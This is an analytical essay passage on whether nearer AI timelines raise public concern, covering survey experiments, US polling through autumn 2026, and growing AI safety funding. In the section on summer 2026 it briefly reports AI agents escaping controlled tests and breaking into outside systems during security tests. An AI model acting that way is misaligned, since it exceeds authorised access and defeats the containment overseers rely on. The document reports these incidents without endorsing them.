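The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people worry more about AI. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, divided at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups got a different date for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), while the control group got no date.

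Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a text were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different.

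UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about whether nearer forecasts increase worry. One passage reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and another that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. The study's abstract supports the second passage. The first probably attributes the effect of reading any forecast to reading a nearer one.

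The texts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would come. The release mentions a slight shift towards earlier dates, but it quotes Menon and Zhang as saying that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations" even when told that human-level AI could be a few years away. Someone who reads "2026" but still expects 2045 doesn't see the danger as near, which limits what the experiment can show about perceived imminence. Some of the climate experiments had the same problem. The result is better evidence about campaigns, because it suggests that advocates shouldn't expect much from simply telling people that the date is close.

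**Why only the 2060 text raised worry**

When each text was compared separately with the control, only the 2060 text raised worry significantly. If nearness caused worry, one would expect the opposite. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant forecast more credible. That is plausible, since the Swedes surveyed a few months later also put human-level AI more than 20 years away, if they expected it at all. Doubts about the nearer forecast also had some merit, as people still do most of the teaching and nursing in December 2026.

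But Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found each forecast, and the difference in credibility would have to be large. With the illustrative hyperbolic weights used earlier (k = 0.25), a harm 36 years away has a weight of 0.10 and one 2 years away a weight of 0.67. People who discounted the future this way would have to find the 2060 forecast nearly seven times as believable as the 2026 one for it to worry them as much. Anyone over about 30 in 2024 will also have reached normal retirement age by 2060, so if the 2060 forecast did worry these people more, they were probably not thinking about their own jobs.

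Chance could explain the pattern just as well. With four groups of about 610 people each, a text has to raise average worry by roughly 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) to pass the usual test of significance. If all three texts really raised worry by 0.10, each would have about a 40% chance of passing, so one pass and two failures would be an ordinary result. Combining the groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09, which could be why the combined effect did pass. On this reading, learning that AI might take jobs worries people slightly, the date makes no detectable difference, and the 2060 result needs no special explanation until another study repeats it.

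**Support for research funding**

One of the policy questions was about increasing funding for AI research, so this is one of the few experiments that come close to testing the fourth step of the chain, from priority to research funding. According to the release, people's policy preferences were essentially unchanged, but it gives no separate result for research funding. Answers to the question are also hard to interpret, because "AI research" covers both making AI safe and making it more capable, and someone frightened of AI might support the first but oppose the second.

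The finding on policy does agree with earlier work. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation, but their support for policies to prepare workers did not increase. Perhaps people who fear losing their jobs don't believe that government retraining would help them, or they already had firm views about welfare that reading a page about robots didn't change.

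### Which harms move people

Other researchers have varied the kind of harm instead of its date. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people to see which might mobilise them most. Messages about jobs and about children did best, while those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction might be a poor campaign theme. First, people push away reminders of their own death. Second, they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself rapidly seems unrealistic. The public's forecasts for software tasks fit this second explanation rather well. Third, people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover. The message test can't separate these reasons,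 because it only shows which themes did better.

The nuclear freeze movement counts against the first reason, since its supporters marched against a war that many thought would kill them all. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not an abstract danger in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That seems right, but it supports the third reason and weakens the first, because it suggests that people can face the thought of mass death when they can picture it. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, although the evidence of its effects is mixed.

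Internet search data provide some evidence from outside the survey as well. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that year. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. His death seems to have led more people to look for information about regulation than years of warnings about human extinction had. However, searches measure attention, not support for any policy, and the press coverage itself would have prompted many of them.

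Social Change Lab ran a larger randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about one kind of AI harm, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index, at 100, while job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index ranks the harms relative to one another, so these scores do not mean that the environmental text moved seven times as many people as the one on extinction.

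Extinction ranked low in both tests, while job loss ranked near the top in one and in the middle in the other. The tests covered different harms and measured responses differently, so the ranking of everyday harms probably isn't stable, and it could also change with the news.

By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes very little effort. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It may be easier to feel angry about a data centre than about extinction, because a data centre has an owner to blame and there is usually a planning authority that can refuse permission.

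### Extinction and present harms

Even if extinction is a weak theme, campaigners might worry that talking about it draws concern away from harms that AI already causes. Critics of the AI safety movement have often made this complaint, which applies the finite pool of worry hypothesis to concerns within a single technology.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. In all the groups, people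 worried much more about immediate harms, such as biased systems, than about extinction.

A weaker version of the complaint could still be true, because attention may be limited even where worry is not, as with climate change during COVID-19. An experiment that asks individuals how worried they are can't detect competition for newspaper space or legislative time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can hold both fears at once, but they don't show that Congress will deal with both at once.

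Hoes and Gilardi's result also helps in interpreting Menon and Zhang's, because it shows that a text as short as a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe. In both studies, people became more worried when they read that a danger existed. How soon the danger would come made little difference in the one study that varied it.

### Near in time or near to one's own life

A harm can be near because it will come soon, or because it will affect oneself, one's family or a place one knows. Advocates often conflate the two, and a text about children using chatbots today is near in both ways. The evidence suggests that nearness to one's own life moves people more. Changing the date had no clear effect in the main experiment, while in the message tests, messages about jobs, children and the local environment did much better than those about extinction.

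The evidence is limited, though. In March 2024, before the AI incidents of 2026, Menon and Zhang's participants read one short text about job loss, not catastrophe.

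## AI: public concern from ChatGPT to the autumn of 2026

AI systems have become far more capable in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If people worry more as a hazard comes closer, American concern about AI should have risen over that time. Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether it did, and Our World in Data notes that such polls on AI are rare.

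### One jump, then a plateau

Pew's question about concern and excitement is one of three that go back to 2023 or earlier. Gallup, in a yearly survey with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. A dash marks a gap in the table.

| | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about human extinction |
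|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | – |

Pew Research Center's December 2022 survey is a better starting point than its 2021 survey, which worded the question differently (Pew Research Center, 2026). It took place about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when few people had used it. By early August 2023, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen by 14 percentage points. In the meantime, millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and prominent researchers and executives had signed public warnings about AI, so the rise has more than one possible cause.

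Pew's figure then stopped rising and stayed between 50% and 52% over the next three years, while AI systems went from answering questions to finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day. This is the best evidence that a hazard can come nearer without the public as a whole growing more concerned. But respondents weigh their concern against their excitement, so the figure doesn't change when someone who was already more concerned than excited becomes frightened. The public also expects slower progress than experts do, so AI may have come nearer without seeming nearer to them.

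Although the total held steady, concern changed in opposite directions among younger and older adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, while it fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs may help explain the rise among young adults, who have most of their working lives ahead of them. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Expectations about jobs don't explain the fall among older adults, who also became slightly more likely to expect losses.

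According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell to 31% by 2025, then rose almost back to its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%.

Fear of extinction also fell and recovered. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about it that April, and a follow-up YouGov poll found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. MarketingProfs reports that the share concerned about AI had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. AI had not become a more distant prospect in the meantime, so the fall looks more like the fading interest Downs described. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise from 37% to 43% in three months. Some of this movement may be noise, because the question is ambiguous. A person can be "very concerned" because extinction seems likely, or because it would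 be terrible even if it is unlikely.

People's worry about their own jobs grew more clearly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned in March 2026 that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023. Saad (2026) reports a similar increase in U.S. workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology, from 20% to 27% in a year. The increase Quinnipiac found came before the alarming events of the summer.

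### The summer and autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

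In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

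Few hazards give pollsters such a good natural test. Pew's long series can't be used here because its last survey ended on 28 June, but some other questions were asked both before and after at least part of the sequence.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% on 17–20 September |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | About the same in March | 53% in late September |
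| AI is advancing or developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 63% on 25–27 July | 64% in a poll published on 8 October |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the series began in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between them is about four points, so chance could explain the whole increase. The August poll also came after the employees' letter and Anthropic's first disclosures, so the increase could reflect the resignation and the company leaders' calls, or a delayed response to those earlier events.

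The change looks small compared with earlier ones. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% in March 2025 to 47% that June, a year before any of these incidents. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight, so the news did reach people. By then, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

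In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. The incidents could have made survival seem less certain without changing expectations about daily life, because a model breaking into a company's computers during a test doesn't affect most people's day. But the 73% is a single reading taken after the news, so it can't show that concern rose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, has the same limitation.

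Polls about the speed of AI development show no surge in concern either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found 63% holding that view in February, and YouGov found the same share in the last days before the open letter. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the October result from the Associated Press and NORC, which was 64%. The match is partly luck, because the three pollsters offered different answer options and 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Even so, a large increase in alarm would probably have shown up.

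Some evidence does point to a faster rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings. Together with the Reuters/Ipsos figures, this evidence makes a modest rise in September likely, but none of it shows a jump comparable to the 14 points of 2023.

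### A growing party gap

The average may understate the change among some groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These readings are three years apart, so liberals may have begun to worry well before the summer.

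In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so in the AP-NORC poll, a gap about twice as wide, although the wording differed. In the September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage, so Republicans heard their own leader reject a slowdown just as company executives were warning the public about AI. Climate change began to divide the parties in a similar way. But large numbers of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and few Americans think either party would handle it better than the other, so party loyalty does not yet decide most people's views on AI.

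### Did fear of losing control collapse?

One result points sharply the other way. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If that is right, this concern fell sharply while AI was improving quickly.

It isn't clear that the two figures come from the same question, asked of similar samples in the same countries. A change in the form of the question could easily produce a gap of 31 points. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only 33% of the same people said harm by autonomous AI agents worried them more than harm by people using AI. A pollster who asked the first question one year and the second two years later would report a 40-point fall in concern even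 if opinion hadn't changed.

No repeated American question shows a drop in concern nearly as large as the one in the Seismic comparison. The largest was on YouGov's question about extinction, where concern fell ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then regained seven by June 2025. Fear of catastrophe probably dipped for a while, but the Seismic comparison is a poor guide to the size of the dip.

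### Whether concern became priority

The summer's events barely changed the answers to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem. The share naming computers or technology rose from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August and September. Worries about AI could be counted in other categories. Someone who expects to lose a job to a machine might say "unemployment", but only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, down from 3% in March. Some of the 13% who named inflation or the cost of living could have been angry about electricity bills, but nobody can tell how many.

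AI also ranked low on other measures of priority from before the summer. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more than any other in a year. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. AI or data centres were picked by 6%, and inflation and the cost of living by 93%. This roughly matched voters' own answers in the early-summer poll that Jain reported, in which 6% put AI among their top two issues.

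Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears seems to contradict all this. AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, both well above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). It was the first year that any fear about AI had reached the top ten. The interviews took place in the spring, so the summer's incidents can't explain the rankings.

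The ranking comes from closed questions, so it measures concern rather than priority. It also depends on how the survey divides up the subject. AI appears in at least five items, including harm to the environment, jobs and personal relationships, and those about jobs and relationships rank just below climate change. The two highest-ranked AI items involve politics and the economy, which frighten Americans anyway. Corrupt government officials rank first overall, and a general financial collapse ranks just above AI's harm to the economy. A person who is afraid for American democracy could easily rate AI's effect on it as frightening without thinking much about AI. The survey therefore shows that Americans fear some harms from AI more than climate change, and others less.

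### Data centres and the midterm elections

AI became a political issue most visibly through data centres, the large buildings that house its computers. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community. Opposition came from both parties and hardened over the summer and autumn, according to Marketplace, and the disputes featured prominently in several major election races.

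Most of this opposition has little to do with how soon AI might become dangerous. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports an early 2026 poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest worry as AI develops, 24% chose blackouts and 21% job losses. Only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 a month to energy bills. The harm is local and already under way, which fits the message tests in which local and environmental harms moved people more than extinction did. But a county that blocks a data centre is not making a decision about AI safety, and developers might remove much of the objection by paying for their own power stations.

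*Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, July 2026) reports a Pew survey in which most voters wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, above all prices. The economy still led in Saad's figures from late October. Candidates of both parties nevertheless campaigned on AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots among their themes.

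Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups favouring more safety did well. Voters may have preferred candidates who wanted regulation, but groups that mostly backed winning Democrats would have done well anyway.

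Politicians may still treat AI as a priority. WilmerHale expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, although President Trump would have to sign it. Legislators can take up an issue that few voters name, as Congress did with Y2K, but they face less pressure to keep working on it if another issue comes up.

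### Causes that changed together

Even where concern rose, the polls can't show that perceived imminence caused the rise, because visible incidents, statements by prominent people and personal experience of AI all changed at about the same time.

People had begun to notice the speed of progress before the summer. In March a slight majority told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share who thought AI was worse than a person at driving a car fell by seven points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by five. The warnings then made the danger seem even closer. Hubinger's prominent public statement included odds for the next ten years, so a poll taken afterwards can't separate the influence of the speaker from that of the timeframe.

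The effect of personal experience is just as hard to isolate. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The Chapman survey found that heavy users of AI worry about it less, which could mean that using it reassures people or that enthusiasts use it more. But in YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Concern has also grown fastest among young adults, most of whom use chatbots. Experience may reduce some fears and increase others, depending on whether a person sees AI as a helpful tool or a replacement.

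Researchers who study climate opinion could separate the effect of weather from that of national politics because some states had a hot year and others didn't. The September warnings about AI reached the whole country at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The presence of data centres varies by county, but comparing counties would mainly show how people react to higher bills and noise. To isolate the effect of perceived imminence, pollsters would have to ask the same people, before and after such news, how worried they are and when they expect AI to become dangerous.

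## AI: who has paid for safety research, and when

Americans were about as concerned about AI in the summer of 2026 as they had been three years earlier, but donors increased their spending on AI safety several-fold over that period. The size of the increase is hard to measure because most totals combine research with training, policy work and campaigning, and funders count their spending differently.

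### Philanthropic money by year

Farquhar (2017) made the earliest careful count of AI safety funding in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. In 2014 two institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work and spent a total of $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and spending was about $6.6 million. Farquhar forecast about $9 million for 2017. These totals include the cost of a few researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, but the table below excludes it.

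*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2025) adds up grants from funders' public records for the years to 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 totals are sums of its entries. The figures for 2019 and 2020 are one-off estimates by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord. The table has no rows for 2018 and 2021.

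| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending at two institutes | CEA |
| 2015 | $2.6m | Spending outside companies, which spent another $0.7m | CEA |
| 2016 | $5.0m | The same, with another $1.6m at companies | CEA |
| 2017 | $7.0m | A forecast of the same, with another $2.1m at companies | CEA |
| 2019 | about $40m | Donors in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to give | 80,000 Hours |
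| 2020 | $10–50m | Money spent on reducing risks from AI | Ord |
| 2022 | $32m | One donor, the FTX Future Fund, from February to August | McAleese |
| 2023 | about $80m | Grants from three large funds | McAleese |
| 2024 | $88m | Grants from the main donors, without governments and companies | McAleese |
| 2025 | $566m | Eight funders, including some grants on other catastrophic risks | Manifund |
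| 2026 | about $1,850m | Thirteen funders' expected giving | Manifund |

Much of the increase between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in what is counted. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. McAleese found $63.6 million of its AI safety grants for 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for the same year, $351 million for 2025, and more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Those three figures use the same definition, so they are the best guide to how fast funding grew.

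### What the totals hide

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion makes up more than half of the 2026 total, but accounts differ on what it covers. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks generally, which would include pandemics. Coefficient says the money is for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and counts more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately. Coefficient's account is probably more accurate, but under either one, the money isn't all for research.

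Public databases miss some of the largest grants. In October 2026 Coefficient's database listed about $287 million for the year from its two main funds for AI and other catastrophic risks. It left out three grants worth more than $240 million in total: $160 million for the research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Anyone relying on the database would have concluded that Coefficient was giving less than in 2025, although it had committed $352 million in August alone. The same problem had come up a year earlier, when a reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) noted that the database might be missing as much as half of 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

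Manifund fills the gaps in its larger database, Trace, with what it calls its "best guesses", and uses AI to assign most of the categories.

The same dollar can also be counted under two funders. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and now makes grants of its own. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, alongside its usual donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men are also paying into a new fund, Lightcone Commons, which expects to give about $45 million. If all the money in these three cases also appeared elsewhere in the list, the overlap would be about $85 million, or under 5% of the total. The $200 million from Longview Philanthropy could include a larger overlap, because Longview mostly advises other donors on where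 to give.

Totals reported by recipients also overlap with those reported by funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from five funders to one research group, and at least three of those funders have their own entries in Manifund's list.

Pledges can take years to be paid, and some never are. Coefficient announced $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, but Epoch AI's *Funders* shows $22.7 million for October 2026, the first year's share of a three-year grant. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan is no longer on its website. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation is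 a guess. Without it, the 2026 total falls to about $1.6 billion.

### The largest grant

Coefficient's grant to Resolution is bigger than McAleese's total for the whole field in 2024, which includes spending by governments and companies. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, wants to strengthen the theory behind alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). It plans to use AI systems for part of the reasoning, so it needs a large computing budget as well as money for salaries. It will pay more than universities and most nonprofits, but it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

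New money for American climate research took over two years to arrive after 1988, but Coefficient confirmed this grant six weeks after the first conversation. A private donor can move this fast because it doesn't need a legislature's vote. Coefficient had also shortened its procedures, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But Resolution begins with a single funder, which has already proved risky for other organisations in the field.

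### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. McAleese estimates that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest donor, gave $46 million in all of 2023. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Many grantees who had received money after 11 August had to give it back.

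OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. Research had lost one of its main sources of money just before the largest recorded jump in public concern about AI, and new funding did not quickly replace it. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also fallen by half and then recovered only half of the loss. Four grantmakers that started after the beginning of 2023 planned to give less than $10 million a year combined, and not all of it to AI safety. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* still described unfilled gaps, even though SFF had just given out more than $19 million in a round it had expected to total $5–15 million.

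Most of the listed money still comes from one funder, Coefficient, which provided 72% in 2025 and should provide about 54% in 2026. Its share is falling because other funders are growing, including the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, and a German investor's new €50 million fund. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), a large general-purpose foundation, has also promised $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

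A fortune built on Facebook shares is less likely to disappear in a week than one built on an unsound exchange. But a solvent donor can still stop funding a field, as the MacArthur Foundation did with nuclear security. Multi-year grants, like those to Epoch AI and Redwood, would give organisations some time to find other support.

### Governments and companies

Britain began funding AI safety earlier than most governments. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, it announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The institute tests new models and funds outside research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard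 AI development* says that £5.6 million of this comes from OpenAI, and other companies and foundations also contribute. More than 800 teams applied in the first round and 60 received grants, so the programme was not limited by a shortage of applicants.

In October 2026 the British government announced a much larger package. The table combines items from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) with smaller ones from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

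| Item | Amount | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | AI safety research, testing and standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Biodefence research |
| Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments | £65m | Biodefence |
| Centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £70m | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence |
| Investment in British AI firms, chip design, local partnerships and other items | £206m | Mostly industry and skills |

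Only the institute's £120 million, about a fifth of the £621 million listed, is for AI safety research, and some of that will pay for testing and technical standards. The new laboratory will research how to use AI to detect and treat disease. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to the laboratory in computing, credits for their own models, and technical help. Such credits cost a company less than their list price, so they are worth less than the same amount in cash.

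In the United States, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays university teams to do safety research on how to interpret and control AI systems and make them reliable. Its current round offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year. The science foundation had earlier set aside $10 million a year for safe machine learning in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

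The chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that this is computing capacity, not grant money, and that nobody has yet named the cloud companies that will supply it. It won't pay salaries, but computing is a large cost in this research, so it could free up other money.

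AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is mostly unknown. McAleese estimated about $32 million a year for four of them (range $19–54 million) by multiplying guesses at the size of each team by typical pay, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The largest team in that calculation had at most 40 people, so the figure is probably far too low for 2026. Companies also pay for some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes $5 million for 11 projects from a fund that several companies support, though the fund now appears to be winding down.

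These sums are small compared with spending on AI itself. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $650 billion in capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres and equipment for AI. The donations expected in 2026 are about 0.3% of that. This comparison overstates the gap, because data centres also serve existing customers and the donations leave out companies' own safety teams, but no plausible correction would close it.

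Public research budgets are less lopsided. *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) sets out £1.6 billion for AI by the end of the decade, about 13 times the AI Security Institute's new funding.

### Why the money came when it did

Public attention does not explain the growth in donations well. Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, whereas Coefficient's largest increases came in 2025 and 2026. Much of the money for 2026 was also already committed or being allocated before the September polls. SFF had closed applications for its main round in April. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that the total money moved by Longview had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. By July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* already expected funding in 2026 to far exceed that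 in 2025. Coefficient made its $352 million of commitments in August and announced in early September that it was on track for $1 billion.

The yearly totals don't rule out a delayed effect from the 2023 jump. People who became interested in AI safety after ChatGPT appeared needed a year or two to learn the subject and start organisations that donors could support.

Government funding follows attention more closely. Britain set up its taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release. It announced its 2026 package a month after the September polls, and the Chancellor said he shared working people's concerns. But officials had probably been preparing the package for more than a month, and the items that respond to those concerns are mainly about jobs, cyber attacks and disease.

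**Visible incidents.** The escapes and break-ins of summer 2026 came too late to have started the growth in funding. They may have sped up some of Coefficient's August grants, but Coefficient doesn't list them among its reasons for giving more. They seem to have had more influence on what donors wanted to fund. SFF announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting rival AI companies to inspect one another for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment. In September, the AI training company Mercor included such escapes among the subjects of a $5 million research fund.

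When people in the field explain where future funding will come from, they most often mention money from AI companies. Resolution expects an "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's shareholders once the company goes public. Most of this money had not arrived by November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund guesses that it will provide about an eighth of the total in 2026.

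Existing donors may already have grown richer from AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also invested. All four fund AI safety. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. The timing is consistent with gains from AI investments, but none of the four has published how much of the increase comes from those shares. Coefficient says its main obstacle to doing more is a shortage of staff time, so money does not seem to have been the limit there.

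The prospect of new wealth has probably already increased spending. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more now partly to give organisations time to hire and plan, so that they can use later donations well. Hanson, by contrast, advises saving money until the danger is closer. The expected donations also help explain why Coefficient is increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in the same year, since a belief that AI is near would not by itself lead it to do so.

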